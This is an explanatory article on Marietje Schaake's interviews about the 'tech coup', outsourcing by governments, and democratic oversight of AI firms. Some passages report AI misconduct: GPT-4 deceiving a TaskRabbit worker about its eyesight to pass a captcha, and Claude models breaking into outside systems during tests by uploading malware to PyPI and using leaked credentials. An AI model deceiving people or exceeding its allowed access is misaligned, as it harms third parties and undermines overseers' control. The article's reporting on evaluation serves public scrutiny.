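# Marietje Schaake's interviews on The Tech Coup and democratic control of AI companies, 2023 to 2025

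## Who Schaake is and what she means by a tech coup

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch former politician who now works on technology policy. She is best known for arguing that technology companies have, over several decades, taken over decisions that belong to democratic governments, which she calls the "tech coup". She sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for the liberal party Democrats 66, working on trade, foreign affairs and technology, and in 2017 she led the EU mission that observed Kenya's election. She then moved to Stanford University, where she has held posts at the Cyber Policy Center and at the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed her to his advisory body on AI in 2023. Princeton University Press published her book, *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley*, in September 2024.

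The Dutch magazine *Maarten!* interviewed Schaake in December 2023, and in January 2024 she discussed AI and that year's elections with Mila Atmos on Future Hindsight's *Make A.I. Work for Democracy* (2024). Most of the other interviews took place around the time her book was published. Justin Hendrix spoke to her days before publication for *Resisting the Tech Coup* (2024), a podcast episode from the non-profit outlet Tech Policy Press. The economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean were more sceptical in Capitalisn't's *Can Democracy Coexist With Big Tech?* on 26 September 2024. She told them she had gone to Stanford to understand the politics of Silicon Valley, and that her view is in many ways a minority one there.

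Written interviews followed that autumn. Scott Nover interviewed Schaake for GZERO's *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?*, and then came Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024), Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…* and a long newsletter exchange in Futurepolis, *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*. Reed Albergotti (2024) interviewed her in October for the news site Semafor in *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, and Andrew Anthony interviewed her for the Observer on 30 November. After Donald Trump's return to the White House, she talked to Alix Dunn in *Is Digitisation Killing Democracy?*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe. The latest of the main interviews is *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Courtney Radsch and Schaake, 2025), which the Brookings Institution released on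 its TechTank podcast in October 2025.

Four EU laws come up in these conversations again and again:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how any organisation may collect and use personal data. It binds governments and the local swimming pool as well as Google.
- The Digital Services Act sets out how online platforms must deal with illegal content and with risks to society, with heavier duties for the largest.
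- The Digital Markets Act stops the biggest platforms from using their position to shut out competitors.
- The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and attaches duties to others according to how much harm they could do.

### What the coup is

When Hendrix asked her to explain the title, Schaake described either a power grab by technology companies or an erosion of democratic governments' power. Unlike a power grab, erosion can go on for decades without anyone intending it, and this difference causes much of the later trouble with the word "coup".

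Schaake's concern includes data centres, undersea cables, microchips, cybersecurity contracts and spyware. She spends much of every interview distinguishing it from the narrower problems that listeners, especially Americans, associate with "technology and democracy", namely disinformation and foreign meddling on social media. She thinks those problems are serious, but conceded to Albergotti that more transparency might show that people overestimate the effect of disinformation on public health. Her thesis could still hold in that case, because it concerns who has the power to decide.

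The coup is also different from monopoly. Some of her favourite examples are small companies, such as NSO Group, which sells the phone-hacking software Pegasus, and Clearview AI, which scraped billions of faces from the internet to build a facial recognition tool. Breaking up large firms would not affect either company. She does not object to break-ups, but she sees competition law as an economic tool that benefits democracy only as a side effect, if at all.

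Radsch asked Schaake what makes this a coup "instead of say just a disruption", the industry's own word for what it does. Schaake answered that chief executives now make consequential decisions about discrimination, national security and who gets to participate in the economy, without any independent check. The distinction is fair, because disruption changes who wins in a market but leaves the same authorities setting the rules, while Schaake claims that the authority itself has moved to the companies. Judging that claim requires following the steps of her argument, which she rarely sets out in order.

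### The argument, step by step

Schaake starts from the observation that companies now make decisions that public bodies used to make. In her GZERO interview she named civil liberties, health care and border control as areas where this happens. A cybersecurity firm chooses which attacks on its networks to disclose, and when. NSO sells anyone with enough money a capability that once belonged to intelligence services. Other firms attack hackers across borders in the name of defending their clients. Elon Musk has decided who in Ukraine may use his Starlink satellite connections. In Kenya's 2017 election, which Schaake observed, voting technology from the French company Safran failed and the Supreme Court annulled the result.

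The list mixes two kinds of power. Breaking into phones and striking back at foreign attackers were state functions, so power moved from the state to companies when companies began doing them. Ranking posts in a feed for a billion people was never the job of a democratic government. Editors and publishers did a little of that work, and the rest is new. Schaake can complain that nobody with a public mandate ever claimed these new powers, but she can't say that companies took them from anyone.

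The second step in Schaake's argument, and the most original, is about outsourcing. On Computer Says Maybe, she said governments came to believe that they had to digitise or be stuck in the Middle Ages. They mostly digitised by hiring companies to analyse their data and run systems for tax offices, universities and hospitals. She sums this up as digitisation meaning privatisation. Schaake (2025) is more careful in *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat*, a paper for an expert meeting at the Dutch Senate, where she writes that this was "vrijwel altijd" (nearly always) the case.

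Once a company runs a system, the government loses, or never hires, civil servants who understand it, and the company owns the information about how it works. When a new technology arrives or the system needs changing, nobody inside the ministry can judge the options. Buying from the market is then the easy choice, so the government buys again and knows even less the next time. Schaake told Hendrix that vendors exploit this by pitching their next product as the solution to the government's lack of knowledge. But the cycle would continue without that pitch, because each purchase can be sensible at the time.

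Third, the companies make decisions without the mandate, openness to inspection and accountability that make a public decision legitimate. Her best examples come from Stanford HAI. In many jurisdictions the police may not hack a suspect's device, so they hire a firm to do it and can say that they don't hack. American state and local governments may not discriminate on certain grounds, yet they use software that does. Journalists can request government records under freedom of information law, but when a contractor holds the records, it can claim commercial secrecy. She also describes part-time Dutch councillors who had to decide on huge data centres while dealing with billion-dollar companies and their lawyers. She says such companies often bid under a name that hides who they are.

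In the police case, the state gains power at citizens' expense by escaping a legal restraint. Schaake recognizes this (she says that governments "hide behind companies"), but it doesn't fit well with an account in which companies take power from governments. Here, both parties to the contract benefit from the lack of accountability.

She concludes from this that democracy loses agency, by which she means the practical ability to see what is going on and change it. This can happen even when the technology works well. A cybersecurity firm that stopped every attack would still decide alone what the public learned about them. The reply that the products are good therefore does not persuade her. Her claim is also hard to test, because a service that works well can look the same from outside whether or not it is under democratic control, until somebody tries to change course.

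### The Dutch tax authority

Schaake gives one example of an attempt, the overhaul of the computer systems at the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst. She says the systems are so old that parliament can pass tax changes and then learn that nobody can carry them out. The overhaul was supposed to take six years. She told Futurepolis in 2024 that the authority would miss that deadline, and told Dunn in 2025 that it had.

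The core of this claim is true. Her figure probably comes from a technical briefing to the Dutch House of Representatives in January 2022, which the trade publication Computable reported. Koos Veefkind, who ran the tax authority's information systems, asked members to request as few changes as possible for the next five to six years. The value added tax (VAT) system was the least flexible and almost impossible to change. Any change to an old system also had to be made twice, once in the old software and again after modernisation. Later that year, Computable reported that the authority could not properly carry out a cut in VAT on fruit and vegetables that the governing parties had agreed, and that the abolition of a tax-free gift for house buyers had to wait two years.

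Two details need correcting. If she has Veefkind's estimate in mind, the six years end in early 2028, so in her 2025 version she announced the failure before the deadline. Parliament could also always make some changes. In a single year the authority assessed the feasibility of more than 150 proposed measures, and it carried out or planned to carry out most of them. The changes that were blocked were large ones, of the kind that elections are fought over. An earlier audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van Financiën*, found no room for structural change to the tax system.

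Her forecast has held up better than her chronology. The state secretary for finance, Marnix van Rij, had hoped in 2022 to have the systems ready by about March 2025. The national audit office's report of May 2026, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), gives these dates for the systems, which together brought in €233.6 billion in 2025:

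| Tax | Work still to do | Planned completion, as of end 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | Phase out the obsolete Cool:Gen software | End of 2027 |
| Wage tax | Renew the whole system | Under revision, after further delay |
| VAT | New core system | June 2027 |
| VAT | Remaining parts, including EU online sales | June 2028 |

Schaake uses the case to illustrate outsourcing, but it is less clear what it proves, since no company seized anything here. Veefkind said the cause was that the people who had grown up with the old systems were retiring and hardly anyone outside the authority understood those systems either. The audit office blames disappointing productivity and politics, because ministers and parliament keep asking for urgent changes that delay modernisation. The government was also responsible for some of the secrecy. In October 2025 the authority dropped a planned replacement for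 its stopgap system for VAT on online sales, but a letter to parliament in November described that decision as still to come, and members learned the truth only in March 2026. Schaake partly concedes these points. She told Futurepolis that one could not call this case the fault of the tech companies, and she blamed a government that trusted technology blindly and neglected its own talent.

What happened next fits her argument much better than the story she tells. The authority could not rebuild the VAT system, so in March 2025 it signed a contract for a ready-made package that an outside company will run. The supplier is not European, and members of parliament objected. The Algemene Rekenkamer wrote that it understood the concern very well, but that a new tender would endanger tax collection and probably bring large damage claims, and that there was no simple solution. This closely matches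 the loop she describes, in which the state loses expertise, buys from companies, and then cannot easily reverse the purchase.

### "Governments can't innovate"

Schaake thinks governments keep outsourcing despite the damage partly because companies have shaped how everyone talks about the choice. When Dunn put to her the common view that governments "can't innovate to save their lives", she replied that this belief is no accident and has been very helpful to Silicon Valley. She thinks it makes sense for a government that lacks a skill to invest in it, and she pointed to independent laboratories whose work ends up serving defence and other public goals. She sees the slogan that regulation stifles innovation in the same way as the belief that governments can't innovate, and she had caught herself starting her own arguments by assuring people that she did not want to stifle innovation.

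Schaake also sees a fear in Europe of "missing the boat" again as a further effect. Europe has no Silicon Valley, so officials rush to adopt AI without asking who will govern it. She also thinks the frame distorts how people see public spending. They complain about what government costs but seldom count what it pays contractors. When Albergotti suggested that AI's scale gives governments leverage, she said that a government asking companies what to do next itself illustrates the coup.

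But Schaake's own Dutch example is the kind of case that makes people believe the slogan. The tax authority had about 4,000 IT workers in 2022, including consultants, and had raised its capacity by ten to twenty per cent over the preceding years, yet it still fell behind. Schaake is right that the belief can be convenient for vendors and that repeating it demoralises officials, but there is also evidence for it. "Invest more" is only a partial answer, because the authority did get more money and staff but lost knowledge when its experts retired.

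### Why technology and not finance?

On Capitalisn't, McLean asked what makes technology more dangerous than big finance or any other large industry that operates across borders. Schaake answered that technology companies hold the data, assess the risks to the infrastructure and also protect it. She said their accumulated data, computing power, capital, talent and lobbyists together keep them ahead of everyone else, an advantage she thinks AI compounds. When Project Syndicate asked a similar question about earlier outsourcing, she added that the products are opaque, personalised and constantly changing, which makes them hard to regulate.

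At least half of this description also fits banks. They have capital, talent and lobbyists, they run payment systems that everybody depends on, and governments have had to rescue them. Schaake's book proposes identifying "systemically important" technology institutions, as regulators already do with banks, and supervising them more strictly. This suggests that the two industries differ partly in how strictly they are supervised, which a government could change.

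Two differences from older industries remain, and the first is breadth. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 508*, Schaake said that older industries were sectors, while technology is a layer that affects nearly every aspect of life, which makes it "a different animal". A national telephone monopoly also reached almost everything, but it did not keep hospitals' records or choose what its customers heard. The second difference is knowledge, and Zingales explained it better than Schaake had. He said that a chemical company has no monopoly over the chemical elements, so outsiders can try to reproduce what it does. A social media company alone holds the data that would show its effects. Without access to that data, a regulator cannot supervise those effects, however strict its legal powers.

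### Whether "coup" is the right word

Hendrix said that a coup suggests violence and uprising, and asked how far this one might go. Schaake answered the question without defending the word. She described the dependency loop continuing for another five to ten years, and thought it imaginable that technology leaders would run for president at the next election. She then said that even the "more mundane and gradual erosion" of elected leaders' power was a problem, though "mundane and gradual" is close to the opposite of what "coup" normally means. In 2025 she drew a useful distinction for Dunn between the direct version, which was technology executives' role in the second Trump administration, and the systemic one her book had described.

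Albergotti raised the companies' view of responsibility. Mark Zuckerberg had recently complained that he and Facebook accepted blame for things that were really political and outside their control. Schaake agreed that one cannot blame everything on corporations, and added that these companies are political players who make very important political decisions. This doesn't answer Zuckerberg, who was disputing whether Facebook caused the outcomes people held against it. A company can have great political power without having caused a given election result. Her own position is still sound, and here again it hardly depends on the claim that Facebook changed any political outcome.

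The harder objection to the word "coup" comes from Schaake's own account of governments. She told Futurepolis that the book is "as much, if not more" a critique of democratic governments as of technology companies, which "have simply taken the space that they've been given". She told GZERO that Democrats and Republicans both chose to leave the industry alone because they believed it would bring the best results, and she told Project Syndicate that politicians across the political spectrum had abdicated their responsibility. A coup removes a ruler who wants to stay, so if elected governments signed the contracts and declined to pass the laws, the companies did not overthrow them.

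Her defenders could answer that governments consented on poor information, much of it supplied by lobbyists, or that officials signed away something that belonged to voters without asking them. Both points have some force, but the second is stronger, because a government may delegate a task but should not give up its successors' ability to take it back. The Dutch VAT contract shows how close an ordinary purchase can come to doing that. Still, badly informed consent and excessive delegation are familiar failures of government, and the EU has passed four large laws despite the industry's lobbying, which a government deposed in a coup could not usually do to those who deposed it.

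The word "coup" fits a narrower set of cases, in which companies acted before any public body had agreed. Clearview collected images of people's faces and then released a finished product. Security firms that attack foreign hackers also act without a mandate. "Abdication" more accurately describes the outsourcing at the centre of Schaake's argument. Abdication is also easier to reverse, because a government that gave power away by contract can take it back when the contract ends, provided it still employs someone who understands the system.

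## What she says is dangerous about AI

Schaake thinks AI makes it much harder for governments to understand what they have handed to companies, and so to take it back. In her interviews, she says that AI extends the power technology companies already hold, that nobody outside these companies can check what they say about their systems, and that they keep the profit while the public bears the risk.

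### New products on old power

When McLean asked on Capitalisn't why AI would be worse for democracy than everything that came before, Schaake began with the companies that build it. She said the leading AI companies already had the advantages she sees in big technology firms generally, such as data and computing power, and had built them up with few guardrails. She told Future Hindsight that large language models could not exist without huge data sets and companies "taking the liberty to scrape the internet". In an August 2023 interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, she called concentrated corporate power the greatest obstacle to reducing AI's harms.

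This fits Google and Meta better than it fits OpenAI, which started in 2015, or Anthropic, which started in 2021. Neither of the newer companies owned a search engine or a social network, but anyone could scrape much of the text they trained on. They lacked money and computing power, and they got a great deal of both from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. So the established companies' power did carry over into AI, but more through money and computing power than through user data.

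Albergotti asked whether models this huge can only be built by very large and wealthy companies, and who else would do it. Schaake replied that the question was whether anyone knew enough about the technology to justify rushing it to market, and called the situation "one live experiment without many guardrails". This didn't answer the question, though she already had part of an answer. In December 2023 she had told Maarten van Rossem and Mirjam Janssen, in *AI bedreigt de democratie* (2023), that Stanford was campaigning for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public pool of data and computing power. Such a pool would help researchers, though it would hardly match what the leading companies spend. She could also have conceded that few companies can build these models and still argued for oversight, since very few companies can build airliners and they are inspected no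 less for it.

### Who carries the risk

Schaake told Atmos that international meetings on AI discussed safety and security but neglected jobs. Goldman Sachs and McKinsey had forecast large net gains for the world economy, but she objected that a job also gives people purpose, pride and a community. Elon Musk had casually told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, to get ready for a jobless society. Schaake thought that even a small percentage of job losses would have enormous political effects, and that companies would keep the savings while the public paid for benefits and retraining. She wanted governments to work out in advance which people were most exposed, since boards hoping to cut a tenth of their staff were unlikely to announce it.

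Most labour-saving machines have divided gains and losses in this way, so AI is a special case only if it spreads faster or further than they did. Her account also leaves out the benefits to users. In the same interview she suggested that AI could help citizens by searching thirty years of a state legislature's records on health care, or by summarising a council meeting for someone who cannot watch it. A more defensible version of her claim is that the people who lose their jobs seldom benefit, and that the companies owe them nothing.

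Schaake told Van Rossem that most democracies forbid discrimination by law, but that people can't know a system has discriminated against them if they can't inspect it. Software that scans CVs, for example, saves an employer money, but a rejected applicant sees only the rejection and can't tell whether an error caused it.

Schaake's Dutch example is the childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. It had used a risk-scoring algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a warning sign. Schaake blamed a government that trusts algorithms more or less blindly, and added that voters eventually punish the politicians responsible for such damage, while the companies hardly suffer. That contrast doesn't fit this case, because no company was central to it. A parliamentary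 inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The scandal supports her worry about hidden discrimination, but the body that discriminated was public and acted under laws that an elected parliament had passed.

### Vaccines, crops and precaution

On Capitalisn't, Schaake proposed applying the precautionary principle to AI, a European legal idea that calls for further study of a product before its release when much about it is unknown. Zingales asked what that would mean for genetically modified crops, and whether she would want to wait twenty or thirty years to learn the long-term effects of new vaccines. He preferred what he described as the American system, in which a company sells its product and is liable if it does harm. Schaake answered that the question about vaccines is who decides when they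 are released, and that accepting a risk should be "more of a public decision than a private decision".

Schaake has the stronger argument on vaccines, the example Zingales picked, and she could have pressed it harder. Regulators in the US and Europe require trials and assess each vaccine before it goes on sale, and they did not wait twenty years to approve the ones for Covid-19.

She never addressed the crops, where his objection is much stronger. European public institutions did decide on those, and have kept nearly all of them out of European fields, although decades of use elsewhere have produced no established harm to human health. Even when it is settled who decides, there is still the question of how much uncertainty they should accept. Unless that is answered, a precautionary rule can block almost anything.

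Liability also has a weakness that Schaake did not use in her argument. People can sue only if they can find out what harmed them, and applicants rejected by software usually can't find out.

### Elections

In January 2024, a year in which some two billion people were due to vote, Atmos asked Schaake whether AI was an existential crisis for elections. She answered in more measured terms that generative AI had made fake accounts, messages and images faster and cheaper to produce, just as several platforms had laid off the staff hired to deal with them. She added that YouTube had stopped acting against videos that disputed the result of the 2020 American election. But she told Future Hindsight that AI would "never be the only factor", and that a presidential candidate who lies about the previous election was "arguably much more dangerous than what any technology can bring".

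Later evidence supports this ranking. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the research and concluded that the fears about generative AI in the 2024 elections had been overblown. Persuading large numbers of voters is hard, however cheap the messages become. Schaake had said she was "not optimistic" about that year, and she was too gloomy about AI's part in it. However, the review covers the tools of 2024, so it can't establish what later systems will do.

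### Checking what companies say

When Van Rossem asked Schaake what the biggest problem was, she said that nobody can independently test what is known about the most widely used algorithms, because a few companies hold all the information. In Robin AI's *EP 2 with Marietje Schaake, former member of the European Parliament* (2025), she called this an "information deficit". She said debates about rules involve "a lot of guessing" and depend on whatever the companies choose to share when it suits them.

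Zingales agreed with Schaake about the problem and suggested making companies share data with public agencies so that researchers could run experiments. He asked how she would reconcile privacy with a government agency holding data from Google and Facebook. Schaake replied that companies are good at using privacy in their own favour, and asked why, if the data are too sensitive for academics, it is no problem for the company to have them. When a company says it has made a language model less discriminatory, she wants it to show how and let others verify the claim. She compares this to airbags, which nobody trusts to be safe on the carmaker's word alone.

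This addresses the companies, but Zingales was worried about the state, which can put people in prison, and Schaake did not respond to that concern. Handing over a copy also creates a new risk, even if the first holder was no safer.

Her airbag comparison works better for chatbots than for social media. Anyone can buy a car and crash it to test its airbags. Similarly, a researcher can send a released model a thousand CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count the rejections, without seeing any user's records. But measuring how a news feed affects its users requires access to their records. One solution is to let researchers study the records on site, so that no data leaves the building.

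Schaake also told the Rockefeller Foundation that engineers inside the companies had admitted to her that even they struggle to understand how their products work. Giving outsiders full access to what a company knows may therefore not be enough for them to understand its products.

### Existential risk

Van Rossem began his interview by saying he had lived for years with the fear of nuclear war and now, if he believed the newspapers, had to be afraid of AI. Schaake described a dispute between experts who foresee the end of humanity and others who want to study what algorithms and mass data collection are already doing. She said almost everyone thinks there is something to worry about. Asked for her own view, she said she did not belong to the "alarmistische school" (alarmist school) that fears doomsday. She was worried by how hard it is to independently verify alarming claims, some of which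 come from very prominent people.

She nonetheless fairly explained the fear that a system might pursue its goal so single-mindedly that it ignores things any person would take into account. Her example was an AI that needed to get past a captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Without being instructed to, it advertised for help on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, saying it could not see well. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023), the model's safety document, confirms that GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker and claimed poor eyesight, but it made the claim only when the worker asked whether it was a robot, and outside testers were prompting it along the way.

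Her position is less neutral than it sounds. If nobody outside the companies can verify the claims, nobody outside can dismiss them either, and calling them "alarmist" dismisses them. She can still consistently say that she doesn't know, and that the companies should not be the only ones able to find out. This position is useful because someone who fears extinction and someone who thinks the fear is marketing would need the same access to settle their argument.

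### The break-ins of 2026

The single-mindedness she described has since appeared in real cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

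Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide anything, so the incidents come nowhere near showing that AI could end humanity. But they do make the fear Schaake was relaying in 2023 look less remote than she implies by distancing herself from the alarmists. They also expose a weakness in her precautionary proposal. A rule requiring more study before release would not have prevented the four incidents, because they all happened in the kind of test that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, and the testing itself caused the damage.

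The way the facts came out supports her point about verification. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It found the fourth incident, which its own search had missed, only while assembling transcripts for an outside check by METR. This non-profit, which grew out of the group behind the captcha test, is now to investigate all four incidents.

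### Evaluators inside the companies

Some laboratories have since given outsiders access. Anthropic and other companies had voluntarily pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it finds those redactions justified.

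OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

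Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" too, but critics think the access assessors have falls well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read staff's internal messages about their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to work more closely with them.

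This is a large change from 2023, when Schaake complained that outsiders could not look in at all. It has already produced a public disagreement, which a company checking itself would have had little reason to publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

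METR is still a check that depends on Anthropic's consent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, arguing that METR has close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's readiness to disagree in print partly weakens the complaint about ties, but the complaint about authority stands. In the same month, Liz Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

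Schaake wanted verification to serve public debate, and the arrangement is weakest on that point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

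Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the full text. Pip White refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), because the missing material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, under the same title (2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

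Byrne has the stronger case. Fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but sharing a confidential copy would largely address that concern. A committee of politicians and their staff may be harder to keep secure than six people on company laptops. Anthropic has shown the evidence to a non-profit it chose and withheld it from elected representatives.

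## Why she wants democratic control, and the objections to it

On Capitalisn't, Zingales asked Schaake what guarantee there was that democratic intervention would improve anything. He said that elected Republican presidents had seriously held back stem-cell research in the United States, probably without making society better off. Schaake answered that there is no guarantee, and she does not claim that public institutions make better decisions than companies. But she said that people know how to use democratic means to reverse a bad rule made by an institution with a public mandate, and have no such means when a big company makes a bad decision.

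Her case depends on this answer. It holds even if voters aren't wise, as long as they and the courts can undo bad public rules and outsiders can't undo companies' decisions.

### Stem cells and faces

Zingales's example mostly supports her. In August 2001 George W. Bush announced on television that federal money could pay for embryonic stem-cell research only on lines that already existed. The rule did not restrict private or state money, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on such research. Congress twice passed bills to loosen the rule, and Bush vetoed both. Barack Obama lifted it in March 2009, soon after taking office. The correction took seven and a half years, which patients could not get back. Still, opponents knew from the start who had made the rule and whom they had to defeat to change it.

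Schaake told Zingales that Facebook objected that Clearview AI's scraping of faces was against its rules, but those rules weren't binding and Clearview went ahead with its product. The company worked in near secrecy until the New York Times exposed it in January 2020, when it had about three billion images. The title of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* (60 billion faces) refers to the present number. She sees the case as a test of whether Europe can enforce its privacy law, and thinks it is going badly.

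The British data regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. The company has contested the fine ever since, and in October 2026 it was before the Court of Appeal, disputing how far British law reaches companies abroad (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). In the United States, people whose photographs Clearview had used agreed to a settlement that would have given them a stake in the company instead of cash. A federal appeals court rejected the settlement because the judges thought its main purpose was to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large fee, according to Bilyk (2026) in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed*.

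A court could order Clearview to delete its data, so "nobody outside can reverse it" is too strong. Clearview argues that such an order could end its business, as Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. But the order would come from a public institution applying a public rule, which is what Schaake is asking for. The market offers no substitute, because Clearview's customers are mainly police forces, and the people in the photographs can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere.

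The two cases show that it is easier to find out who made a public decision and how to change it. That is a real advantage, but the cases don't show that democracy corrects its mistakes faster. The same ability to change decisions also lets voters reverse good rules, a drawback Schaake seldom mentions. She praises the American government's decision to stop using commercial spyware, but that was an executive order, which any later president can cancel.

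### What she would have governments do

Her remedies are meant to give governments knowledge, bargaining power and rules they can enforce.

Schaake proposes that lawmakers get technical knowledge from a technology service for parliaments. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she said the model was the European Parliament's legal service, which checked every proposal and amendment during her ten years there and was open to members of any party. Technologists would explain how a product works and whether a draft law would achieve its aim. Lobbyists now do much of this explaining. She told Hendrix that a lawmaker who doesn't know that spyware can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything will not make it a priority. Schaake would also like to revive the US Office of Technology Assessment, a similar service that Congress closed in 1995.

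Schaake wants governments to use procurement as bargaining power. They would write transparency and privacy requirements and penalties for discrimination into their contracts, and draft model contracts for the schools, libraries and hospitals that can't negotiate with a large supplier. Under her "three strikes" rule, software and cybersecurity companies would lose access to government contracts after a few cases of negligence or discrimination. She told Futurepolis that Microsoft, with its many security breaches, would be "very eligible" for exclusion.

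Her interviewer there objected that Microsoft had earned about $500 million from American federal contracts in 2023, or 0.2 per cent of its revenue, and knew the government could hardly manage without it. Schaake replied that governments can still change the contracts. The figure leaves out state and foreign governments, but her reply doesn't address the government's dependence on Microsoft. A threat to drop a supplier works only if there is another supplier. Three strikes would therefore mainly hurt smaller companies that depend on government work, and would have the least effect on Microsoft, the company she named.

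Some of her proposals are much simpler. Companies that want land, water and power for a data centre would have to say who they are and publish the environmental effects. Contractors doing government work would face the same public scrutiny as the government. She would ban or tightly restrict spyware, data brokers, facial recognition and cryptocurrency. She said any democratic government may decide that a technology is too harmful to exist. She admits that companies would evade such bans, but points out that Belgium put chemical companies on trial for illegal exports to Syria, which it could not have done without a law.

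She also wants legislators to write laws around principles such as non-discrimination and transparency, and let regulators apply them to new technologies, because a law that describes a particular technology is out of date by the time it takes effect. Each law would require a review, perhaps every four years. Regulators would get more money, more skilled staff and the power to impose penalties large enough to hurt. On the unSILOed Podcast, she said that regulation's biggest fans should be its biggest critics, and that Europe had oversold the GDPR and enforced it poorly.

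Finally, governments would pay for alternatives, including social media platforms that no technology company owns, and would attach public conditions to the research they fund. She thinks they could find the money by redirecting some of what they now pay contractors.

### Why antitrust is not enough

Schaake doesn't campaign for breaking up the largest companies because, as she told Futurepolis, competition law already allows it. She also doubts that breakups would do much for democracy. Antitrust law is concerned with harm to competition, so ten firms could compete to sell phone-hacking software without violating it.

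On Future Hindsight, Schaake said that cases and appeals can last five to seven years, long enough for a company to capture a market, and that they often end in a fine. Her example was Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, where she thought a regulator might instead have ruled that the merger should never have happened.

Both points are fair, but she underrates how much her other remedies depend on competition. If Microsoft had several real rivals, a government could credibly threaten to drop it. Schaake also wants technology law to look more like antitrust law, which she admires because its few broad principles have lasted a century. But antitrust cases take so long partly because the parties have to argue in court about what those principles mean. Technology law based on broad principles would date more slowly than detailed rules, but it would probably take longer to enforce.

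### Governments that abuse their power

Zingales agreed with Schaake that concentrated power is dangerous, but he thought the state's power was worse because the state can lock people up. Governments use Pegasus to spy on phones. A government that controls the technology companies also controls their data, and he gave China as an example of the result.

Schaake replied that regulation doesn't necessarily make a government stronger. Under the GDPR, for instance, regulators can fine public bodies too. She told Project Syndicate that China's main lesson for democracies is that a state can make a huge difference if it chooses to assert itself, though she doesn't see China as a model.

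Schaake's reply works for rules that limit what anyone may do with data or a hacking tool. A ban on facial recognition, for example, would stop the police as well as Clearview from using it. Her reply works less well for rules that give officials discretion, and the broad principles she prefers would give them a lot.

Clearview also shows why the first kind of rule is hard to get. Cushing and Masnick note in Techdirt's *Stories about: "clearview"* that ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, pays the company for its tool. A government that benefits from a product has little reason to forbid it. Schaake told Futurepolis that spyware is bad but that it is worse when democratic states use it for their own benefit. She said the European law she worked on restricted spyware exports but left governments in Europe free to use it at home. Zingales is therefore right to ask who will pass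 rules that restrain state power, even though he is wrong that all regulation increases it.

### Liability instead of regulation

Zingales preferred to let injured people sue, because he thought individual rights are safer when courts enforce them. He said that even a perfect democracy lets the majority overrule the minority, and he worried that a government with power over speech might forbid people to defend a free Palestine.

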